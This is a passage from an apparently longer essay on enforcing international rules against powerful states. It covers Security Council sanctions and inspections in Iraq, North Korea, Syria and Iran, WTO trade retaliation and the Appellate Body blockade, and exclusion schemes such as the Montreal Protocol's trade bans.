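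In April 1991 the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the embargo would stay until it did. The Council created a special commission to inspect and destroy the weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Before the war the agency had visited only the sites Iraq declared and missed a large secret programme. The new inspectors had the right to go anywhere. That September, Iraqi troops held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after they found papers on the nuclear programme. Iraq let them leave with the papers after the Council protested.

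By 1998 the commission had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and over 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, and inspectors demolished the programme's main factory the following year. The IAEA removed all the nuclear material that Iraq could have used directly in a weapon.

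Agreement in the Council weakened for several reasons. The embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis, even after the Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. France and Russia had debts to recover and oil contracts to gain. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. This reduced Iraq's incentive to disarm, because a sanction that will continue whether or not a state complies gives it no reason to comply, and so drops out of the inequality used earlier.

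In October 1997 China, France and Russia abstained on a resolution threatening to ban Iraqi officials from travelling. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without a new Council vote. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. Reports soon emerged that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership, which made it easier for Iraq's defenders to portray the inspectors as spies.

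The Council agreed once more in November 2002, when it unanimously gave Iraq a final chance. American troops were gathering nearby, and Iraq admitted the inspectors within weeks. The inspectors had overseen the destruction of about seventy illegal missiles by March 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded without a further resolution. The survey team the invaders sent afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had largely disarmed but could not prove it, because it had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records.

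### North Korea, sanctioned by unanimous votes

In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex and concluded that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. The IAEA board found North Korea in breach in April 1993 and referred it to the Security Council.

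The Council only called on North Korea to cooperate, and China abstained even on that. A bilateral deal in October 1994 did more. The United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on the plutonium programme, and the freeze lasted eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and again declared that it was leaving the NPT. The board referred the case to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed nothing for more than three years.

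The Security Council acted only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. All fifteen members voted for sanctions five days later, and the Council unanimously tightened them after each of the five later nuclear tests and several missile launches. The sanctions at first targeted weapons and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 they had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year.

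China accounted for around nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, so it was the main enforcer of the Security Council's sanctions. In 2018 it reduced its imports from North Korea by almost nine-tenths, according to its own customs figures. But China did not want the North Korean government to collapse, and it had insisted that the sanctions allow some oil deliveries. Smugglers also transferred oil and coal between ships at sea, and North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency to replace some of the lost income. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about fifty nuclear warheads.

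The Council's agreement on North Korea ended in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed tighter sanctions. Russia began to buy North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024, after failing to obtain an expiry date for the sanctions, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, while China abstained. The veto ended fourteen years of UN expert monitoring, as Britain's ambassador noted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

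The sanctions on North Korea are still binding. Later that year the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up their own monitoring team, which publishes reports but has no mandate from the Council. The team can expose violations, including Russia's, but governments that dislike its reports can dismiss them as the work of North Korea's opponents.

### Syria's chemical weapons

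In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus held by opponents of the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. On 14 September it agreed with Russia, Assad's protector, that Syria would instead surrender its chemical arsenal. Syria joined the treaty that bans such weapons, and the Security Council unanimously made the plan binding.

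The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspection body for the Chemical Weapons Convention, then had to remove Syria's stockpile during the country's civil war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its army brought them to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried most of them away under naval escort. The last declared load left in June 2014. An American ship with special equipment neutralised some 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Russia secured the cooperation of Syria, its ally, and the United States threatened force and supplied much of the equipment.

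Two years earlier, in June 2011, the IAEA board had referred Syria to the Security Council over a secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action. The agency had good evidence in that case too, but the United States made no threat and Russia had no reason to offer a deal.

The chemical agreement covered only what Syria declared, and chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine in three attacks and used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent.

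The Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke the agreement, but doing so required another vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. In October and November Russia vetoed the joint team's renewal three times, and the team disbanded.

The OPCW could do more without the Council's permission, because Russia has no veto in that organisation. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Its investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for further attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2021 the members imposed a very small penalty for these gas attacks on civilians by suspending Syria's voting rights.

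After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW reported in 2025 that it might have to examine more than a hundred sites, several times as many as Assad had declared. Destroying 1,300 tonnes still ensured that neither Assad nor any rebel could use them, but the number of sites shows why inspectors are careful to speak of a "declared" stockpile.

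### The snapback on Iran

After the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Tehran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members and Germany to strict limits on its programme. The Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 and lifted its sanctions in return.

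Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any new sanctions. The agreement therefore included the snapback, a rule under which the old sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A participant that believes Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments raises this in the agreement's Joint Commission, which has up to thirty-five days to settle the matter.
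2. If that fails, the participant may notify the Security Council, which starts a thirty-day clock.
3. If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If no such resolution passes within the thirty days, the old sanctions return automatically.

A veto normally protects the accused state, but here it has the opposite effect because the vote is on whether to continue the relief.

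| | Ordinary vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| What the resolution would do | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| What happens after a veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| What happens if the Council does nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Russia and China could not stop the process, because any other permanent member could veto the resolution needed to continue the sanctions relief. They had agreed to this rule in 2015, though it might later work against a country they protected.

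President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran then gradually exceeded the agreement's limits and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent. The agreement allowed 3.67 percent, and weapons need roughly 90 percent. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, arguing in a letter circulated at the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and gave it a permanent right to do so. Most Council members dismissed the claim because the United States had left the agreement.

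France, Germany and Britain had stayed in the nuclear deal with Iran. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran had over 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than forty times the agreed limit. The snapback, which could restore UN sanctions, was due to expire on 18 October with the rest of Resolution 2231. According to Security Council Report, the three governments had offered to extend that deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They thought Iran had not taken up the offer.

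On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the agreement for six months failed by the same margin. Both resolutions fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so no veto was required to defeat them. The old sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

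### How Russia and China dispute it

Russia and China maintain that none of this had any legal effect. Together with Iran, they argue that the three European governments lost the right to trigger the snapback by siding with the United States after it withdrew and by keeping sanctions of their own. They also claim that the Europeans skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025 and the old sanctions ended with it. Britain replied during the first vote that the resolution required only a notification from a participant, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

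The Europeans have the stronger textual argument. Unlike the United States in 2020, they had never left the agreement, and most Council members treated their notification as valid. The procedural complaint has more substance, because the Europeans started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it, so it is debatable how far they had completed it. Iran also has a fairness argument, since it accepted the limits in exchange for trade and received much less trade than it expected after the American withdrawal. But the Council did not make the snapback conditional on how much Iran had gained.

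Russia and China couldn't veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct enforcement. The UN's political chief reported that the secretariat had restored the sanctions list and the committee's website (United Nations, *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*). But by September 2026 the Council still had not agreed on a chair for the committee, so the committee could not work. Russia and China also rejected all eight experts the secretariat proposed for the monitoring panel, according to diplomats cited by The National. Eleven Council members supported an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026.

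Britain insists that the sanctions on Iran still bind every UN member, while Russia's ambassador says they do not exist. France has said it will study how to enforce them. One option, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*, is a monitoring team outside the Council like the one for North Korea. The snapback prevented a veto from stopping the sanctions' return, but a veto could still block the Council from monitoring them. A bank in Paris freezes Iranian assets, but a government that considers the sanctions void has no reason to order its own banks to do the same.

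### The strikes and the loss of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement because it had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Security Council had authorised neither attack, and the Arms Control Association calls both illegal.

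The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against the country, according to an agency report reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second, longer war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting eased in April. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Inspectors still had no access to the bombed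 sites in November.

On 9 September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed. The board had to hold this second vote because a finding of breach does not automatically refer a state to the Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because he expected Russia and China to block any action. On 27 October Russia and China voted against holding a Council meeting on Iran, but eleven members outvoted them, and the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

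Grossi told that meeting that his inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. Before the first strikes, they had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By 13 November they still could not verify the whereabouts of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the agency's measure, the 60 percent stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. This does not prove that Iran has diverted the uranium to a weapon. Grossi said remote monitoring had shown no sign that Iran was rebuilding the bombed sites, but warned that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

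On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi maintains that no state can unilaterally suspend its inspection duties. He has also repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

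Grossi is right about the law, but Iran's objection has a practical basis, because inspectors could now reveal where the surviving uranium is, which would help anyone planning another strike. A threat of force helped open Iraq to inspectors in 2002, whereas the attacks on Iran damaged its enrichment plants but also gave its government a reason to keep inspectors out.

### What agreement among the great powers achieved

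When the permanent members agreed, they secured the destruction of large arsenals in Iraq and Syria. But Iraq had just lost a war, Syria expected American bombing within days, and neither had a nuclear weapon to deter an attack. The two cases therefore don't show how much of the result came from the Council's unity and how much from the military threat.

The Council was also united in its votes against North Korea, but no comparable threat of force backed them. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, the South Korean capital, which made any attack extremely dangerous, and North Korea had already tested a nuclear bomb by the time the Council imposed its first sanctions. Its leaders had also watched the United States invade Iraq, which turned out to have no such weapons. They probably saw giving up the bomb as a danger to their own survival, so C in the inequality was enormous. China's support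 for the sanctions increased the harm North Korea suffered for keeping the bomb, but China limited that harm to avoid risking the government's collapse.

Sanctions with no expiry date stay in force even if the Security Council no longer agrees on them. The 1990 embargo on Iraq was one example. Lifting it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. David Caron, an American law professor, called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. The snapback used the same principle to restore sanctions. For the same reason, Russia cannot lift the sanctions on North Korea by itself, although it voted for them. Expert panels must be renewed regularly, so Russia could end the panel on North Korea by vetoing the renewal.

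If a single great power can keep sanctions in place forever, the target may doubt that complying will end them, as Iraq had reason to after Albright's speech. An expiry date makes the promise of relief more believable, but it also lets the target wait for its protector to block renewal.

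## Trade retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules for more than 160 members, leaves the penalty to the state that won the case. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may retaliate with the WTO's permission by withdrawing trade benefits it owes the loser, usually by raising tariffs. No single government can veto that permission, whereas any of five governments can veto Security Council sanctions. The harm from retaliation depends on how much the loser sells to the winner.

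### From complaint to retaliation

A state accepts the WTO's jurisdiction when it joins, so another member can sue the United States or China without asking for consent. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, sued the United States in 2003, complaining that American laws shut out its online gambling companies even though the United States had promised to open its market in recreational services. The case went through every stage of the procedure (WTO arbitrators' decision, *United States*, 2007; IP-Watch news service, 2014).

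| Stage | What happens | In the gambling dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle | 2003 |
| Panel | Trade specialists decide whether the defendant broke the rules | Ruled for Antigua, 2004 |
| Appeal | Three members of the Appellate Body review points of law | Upheld part of the ruling, April 2005 |
| Time to comply | The loser gets a "reasonable period", which an arbitrator can set | Until 3 April 2006 |
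| Compliance review | A panel checks what the loser has changed | Found non-compliance, May 2007 |
| Arbitration | If the loser objects to the proposed retaliation, arbitrators set the amount | $21 million a year, December 2007 |
| Authorisation | The winner receives permission to retaliate | Requested in January 2013 |

A WTO ruling becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts it. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, adoption required consensus, so the losing side could block a ruling by objecting. In 1995 members replaced this rule with what *WTO Dispute Settlement* (Ala’i 2026) calls "reverse consensus", under which the body adopts a ruling unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule applies to requests for permission to retaliate.

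Arbitrators normally limit retaliation to the value of the trade that the winning government is losing. In the gambling case, they accepted that retaliation exists to "induce compliance" but held that this did not justify a higher amount. Losses from before the compliance deadline do not count, so a government can break a rule throughout years of litigation without facing retaliation for that period. The harm from a sanction, S in the earlier inequality, therefore depends on what the winner lost rather than what the loser gained from the breach.

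### How often losers comply

Defendants at the WTO nearly always lose at least part of the case. Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* puts the average loss rate over twenty-five years at 92 percent, and the American rate at 89 percent. Most losers then comply. Davey's *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement* reports a compliance rate of 83 percent for the first ten years, and several of the ten cases then outstanding have since ended. The removal of the loser's power to block rulings may not explain this record, because Robert Hudec found in 1993 that the older system, which allowed such blocking, had successfully resolved about 80 percent of its cases.

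*Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma 2026) gives much lower figures, but they measure the share of complaints that were resolved, with or without a ruling. The study covers 327 complaints filed against the European Union (EU), the United States, China and Russia up to September 2025. It counts 52 percent of those against the EU as resolved, 47 percent for China, 46 percent for the United States and 36 percent for Russia. "Resolved" includes settlements and withdrawn complaints as well as rulings that the loser reported carrying out. Many of the unresolved complaints never reached a ruling, so they did not necessarily end in defiance.

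In her figures, when one of these four powers sued another, the dispute ended in a resolution 42 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when any other member sued. The gap could be due to chance, and the four may bring harder cases against each other. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a powerful complainant always gets its way.

### Winners with large markets

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of 8 to 30 percent on most steel from Europe, Asia and South America. Eight WTO members sued and won, and the Appellate Body confirmed the main findings on 10 November 2003. The EU had a list of American goods ready for retaliation, and special rules for such emergency tariffs let it act without waiting for a compliance period or arbitration. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, six days before the WTO adopted the ruling, according to the European Commission's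 record of the case.

The EU had threatened tariffs on $2.2 billion of American exports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Steel Tariffs Are Judged Illegal*, that was about 1.5 percent of the $150 billion in goods the United States sold to Europe each year. The possible targets included Florida citrus and motorcycles assembled in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Bush faced an election the next year.

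Bush said the tariffs had "achieved their purpose" by giving steel companies time to restructure. The steelworkers' union called his decision "capitulating to European blackmail", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*. The timing supports the union's explanation, because European retaliation was due to start in mid-December. But American manufacturers that bought steel had also opposed the tariffs, so Bush gained some support at home by lifting them. The threat of retaliation probably mattered a great deal, though the government had other reasons to comply.

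A dispute over an American tax break for exporters provides somewhat better evidence, because the EU actually retaliated. In 2002 arbitrators allowed it to impose countermeasures worth just over $4 billion a year. The EU introduced a 5 percent tariff in March 2004 and raised it by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax break that October.

Retaliation by a country with a large market does not always secure compliance. From 1999 the United States retaliated against the EU, at about $117 million a year, over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU kept the ban, and in 2009 the United States accepted a larger import quota for hormone-free beef instead. The sum was small for the EU, and lifting a food-safety rule would have been unpopular with its voters.

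### Antigua's $21 million

Antigua asked to impose $3.443 billion a year in retaliation, assuming that the United States would have complied by opening its whole online gambling market. But the Appellate Body had accepted that American gambling laws protected public morals. It had faulted the United States only for not showing that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike in remote betting on horse races. The arbitrators therefore counted only Antigua's losses in horse-race betting, which they estimated at $21 million a year, less than 1 percent of the claim. One of the three arbitrators disagreed with this approach.

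The United States exported about $1.65 trillion of goods and services in 2007, or $21 million roughly every seven minutes. The same sum was more than 1 percent of Antigua's annual economic output.

Antigua would also have struggled to retaliate for even that much. Under WTO rules, a winning country should retaliate first in the sector where the breach occurred, then in other sectors under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement only if neither option is practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough. Antigua bought about $102 million of services a year from the United States, so in principle it could have restricted a fifth of them. But its main service imports were transport, travel and insurance, and its economy depended on tourism. The arbitrators accepted that restricting these services could harm Antiguans and have almost no effect on the United States.

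The arbitrators therefore allowed cross-retaliation, which means withdrawing benefits under a different agreement. Antigua could suspend American intellectual-property rights worth $21 million a year, for instance by letting local companies sell American films or software without paying the owners. This would not raise prices for Antiguans. But Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, warns that such a scheme may be difficult and costly to run, even if it gives small countries more leverage. In 2013 the American government also warned that the scheme would deter foreign investors from Antigua.

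By September 2017 Antigua had not used its right to retaliate. Its ambassador put the accumulated losses at more than $200 million and told the WTO that Antigua had rejected an American offer of about $2 million, according to IP-Watch (2017). The US trade representative's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending.

Larger economies got more out of the same ruling. After losing the case, the United States set out to withdraw its promise to open its gambling market, according to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*. A member that withdraws a promise must negotiate compensation with the members affected. In December 2007 the United States agreed to give the EU, Japan and Canada better access to other service sectors, but it reached no such agreement with Antigua.

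### Brazil and the cotton subsidies

Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies in 2002 and won two years later. The United States removed one export subsidy, but a compliance panel found in 2007 that it had not done enough. Brazil then asked for permission to impose $2.681 billion in trade retaliation, and arbitrators granted $294.7 million in August 2009, according to McGivern's (2009) commentary for the law firm White & Case.

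That amount was for a single past year. It combined a fixed $147.3 million for cotton payments with a variable part that depended on an American programme of export-credit guarantees. *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) reports that the same formula, applied to 2008 data, gave $829.3 million for 2010.

The arbitrators let Brazil cross-retaliate only above a yearly threshold. Brazil drew up a preliminary list of 222 American goods worth $561 million, with duties of up to 100 percent, and planned to make up the remaining $268.3 million by suspending rights such as copyrights and patents. Suspending these rights threatened American drug companies and film studios, which gained nothing from cotton subsidies and had influence in Washington. Antigua could threaten the same companies, but they had far more to lose in Brazil, which had almost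 200 million people.

In April 2010, shortly before the retaliation was due to begin, the two governments reached a preliminary agreement. The United States would pay $147.3 million a year to a Brazilian cotton institute and change its credit guarantees, and Brazil would hold off on retaliating. The payments stopped in October 2013, when the American government said it no longer had authority from Congress to make them. In 2014 the United States made a final payment of $300 million. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and accepted limits on new cotton complaints, according to The Hagstrom Report's *History of the Brazil-U.S. cotton case*. IATP, an American farm-policy institute, calls the sum "relatively paltry" and calculates that $147 million of it only covered a year of missed payments. On the agreed schedule, the payments from 2010 to 2014 come to just under $800 million.

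By threatening retaliation, Brazil won money and changes to the guarantees, but it did not end American support for cotton. Washington in effect paid Brazil to tolerate much of that support. Four West African cotton producers, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, had sought compensation through trade negotiations instead of a lawsuit, and they did not share in the settlement.

| Dispute | Winner | Sought or threatened | Authorised | What the United States did |
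|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | EU and seven others | $2.2 billion by the EU | No arbitration needed | Lifted the tariffs |
| Cotton | Brazil | $2.681 billion | $294.7 million, later $829.3 million | Paid almost $800 million, changed some programmes |
| Gambling | Antigua | $3.443 billion a year | $21 million a year | Offered about $2 million |

In these disputes the United States conceded more to winners with larger markets. The cases also differed in how hard it was to comply, since opening the country to foreign gambling would have been harder to defend than lifting a temporary tariff. But the compensation deals over gambling all concerned the same breach, and the large economies still obtained something that Antigua did not. Retaliation can therefore win concessions from a great power, provided its exporters have enough to lose in the winner's market.

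### How the United States stopped the Appellate Body

Retaliation normally has to follow an adopted ruling, and the United States has found a way to prevent adoption by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. The body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. Unlike the adoption of rulings, appointments require ordinary consensus, so a single objection can block them. The United States refused new appointments under Presidents Trump and Biden. By 11 December 2019 too few members remained to hear a new appeal, and the last member's term ended in 2020.

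The WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a loser can postpone adoption indefinitely by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. This gives losers back the veto that members abolished in 1995. Trade lawyers call the tactic appealing "into the void". Lester reports in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that losers have used it against most panel rulings. Any member can take advantage of the American blockade, as Indonesia did in December 2022 after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on nickel-ore exports.

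The United States has used this escape against China. In September 2020 a panel upheld China's complaint about American tariffs on about $250 billion of goods (Space War, *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs*, 2020). The United States appealed the following month and kept the tariffs. In January 2026 another panel found for China over American clean-energy tax credits and recommended that the United States withdraw them by 1 October (The Business Times, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*, 2026). The United States appealed that ruling on 24 February, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the ninety-fifth time (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

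American officials argue that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and they have listed fifty-six examples from 2000 to 2019. Kucik's data show that the Appellate Body relied heavily on its own earlier rulings, citing them more than 5,000 times in its first eighty reports. He estimates that it followed precedent 77 percent of the time and extended it 10 percent of the time. The American loss rate was close to the average, which counts against bias but does not resolve the American complaint, since judges could exceed their powers while treating every defendant equally.

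Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It covers only disputes between its participants, who promise to take any appeal to arbitrators instead of the empty Appellate Body. The EU, China, Japan and Brazil have joined. The arrangement cannot help a member that wins a case against the United States, which has not joined. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders in patent cases, so the arrangement has produced a final decision against at least one great power.

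### Dispute settlement in 2026

Governments still use the system. Members began thirteen disputes in 2025, up from ten the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) counts six complaints that year about the Trump administration's tariffs. A ruling can also help the parties bargain before WTO members adopt it. After a panel reported in July 2026 on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, China and Türkiye repeatedly asked the WTO to put off the vote while they negotiated.

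American courts, not the WTO, overturned the tariffs of 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for his worldwide tariffs did not authorize them. He replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under another law, and in May a trade court found that tariff unjustified too but blocked it only for the three importers that had sued, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration appeals latest court loss on tariffs*. These decisions fit Koh's view that domestic courts can restrain a great power where foreign governments cannot. But the judges applied American statutes, not WTO rules, and the administration was already preparing further tariffs under a third law.

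Brazil is now challenging two such tariffs, one of 25 percent and one of 12.5 percent, each with some exemptions. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A defendant can block only the first request, so Brazil can obtain a panel at a later meeting. But if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and so keep the ruling from taking effect. At the November meeting the United States also rejected, for the 102nd time, the proposal to fill the Appellate Body, which 132 WTO members now support. Members have also discussed preventing such appeals by making panel rulings final, but they have not agreed to it.

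Some governments have prepared to retaliate without the WTO's permission. A 2021 EU law allows this when the losing country appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body and refuses arbitration, and Brazil adopted similar powers in 2022. A winning country that retaliates this way risks counter-retaliation, and no arbitrator sets a limit that both sides accept. The EU buys enough American goods to make the threat credible, but Antigua would have even less protection than it had under the WTO's procedure.

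## Exclusion from markets and seizure of assets

Antigua had to retaliate alone against a country that supplied more than half of its imports. Exclusion spreads enforcement among many states. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that law can work without police if outsiders deny a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and left private people to act against anyone the courts had outlawed. Hathaway and Shapiro find the same method throughout international law, in fields as different as trade and the postal service.

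### What exclusion needs

Exclusion requires a benefit worth having and a way to withhold it. It also fails if the excluded state can easily get the benefit elsewhere. In the earlier inequality, B was the value of the cooperation that a defiant state loses. If V is the full value of the benefit and *a* is the share that other suppliers can replace, then

B = V(1 − a)

Suppose a state loses 5 by complying, exclusion would deprive it of a benefit worth 8, and nothing else matters. If outside suppliers can replace a fraction *a* of that benefit, the state complies only if 8(1 − *a*) is at least 5, so exclusion fails once *a* exceeds 37.5 percent. A scheme with more members is therefore stronger, because each new member increases what an excluded state loses and leaves it fewer alternative suppliers.

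Sometimes a state is already so isolated that other countries have little left to withhold. Hathaway and Shapiro gave the example of Myanmar in 2011. Other states may contribute so much that excluding them hurts the remaining members, who may then prefer to overlook the breach. This gives powerful states an advantage.

Treaties can require their members to exclude a rule-breaker or merely allow them to. Requiring exclusion usually works better, because exclusion also harms those who impose it, but a requirement is harder to agree on. In 1963 the Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa over apartheid, and Britain and France abstained. The embargo became mandatory only in 1977. Most schemes also require a common body to rule on the breach first, since cooperation could soon collapse if every member punished every breach it thought it saw.

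| System | Benefit | Who withholds it | Role of large markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in certain chemicals and products | Customs services of member states | Essential at the start, less so as others joined |
| Financial Action Task Force | Easy access to foreign banks | Private banks and their regulators | Essential, especially the American market |
| Port-state inspection | Permission to sail or to enter port | Port officials | Any port can detain a ship, but busy ports matter more |

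### Trade bans to protect the ozone layer

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty because no country can be shut out of the benefits of a healthy ozone layer. Under the trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had a year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined. Bans followed on exports to those countries and on products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. According to UNEP, a state that has joined the treaty but not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. The parties can exempt an outsider that fully complies and submits data to prove it.

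*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, gives two reasons for such bans. They encourage outsiders to join, and they prevent free riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' efforts without making any of its own.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined, so it could hardly start without the large industrial economies. Once those economies had joined, the treaty's trade bans meant that countries outside it lost their best customers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it cut its use of the chemicals anyway to avoid the bans. The WTO records that the Protocol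 entered into force in 1989 and reached universal ratification in 2009.

Countries had reasons to join besides the trade bans. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching to them. So nobody can say how many countries would have joined without the bans.

Members that break the Protocol can lose their trading rights too. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons. The other members allowed it to export the chemicals only to a few former Soviet states, over its objections, and tied foreign aid to progress. Russia ended production by the end of 2000, and foreign donors paid for the closures. The trade restriction and the aid came together, so we cannot separate their effects, but the combination worked on a permanent member of the Security Council. It helped that Russia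 was poor at the time and that stopping production did not threaten its security.

China later complied without any trade penalty. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose again after 2012, and in 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and emissions fell. The companies responsible were already violating Chinese law, so Beijing could correct the breach without giving up a policy of its own.

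### Banks and the money-laundering lists

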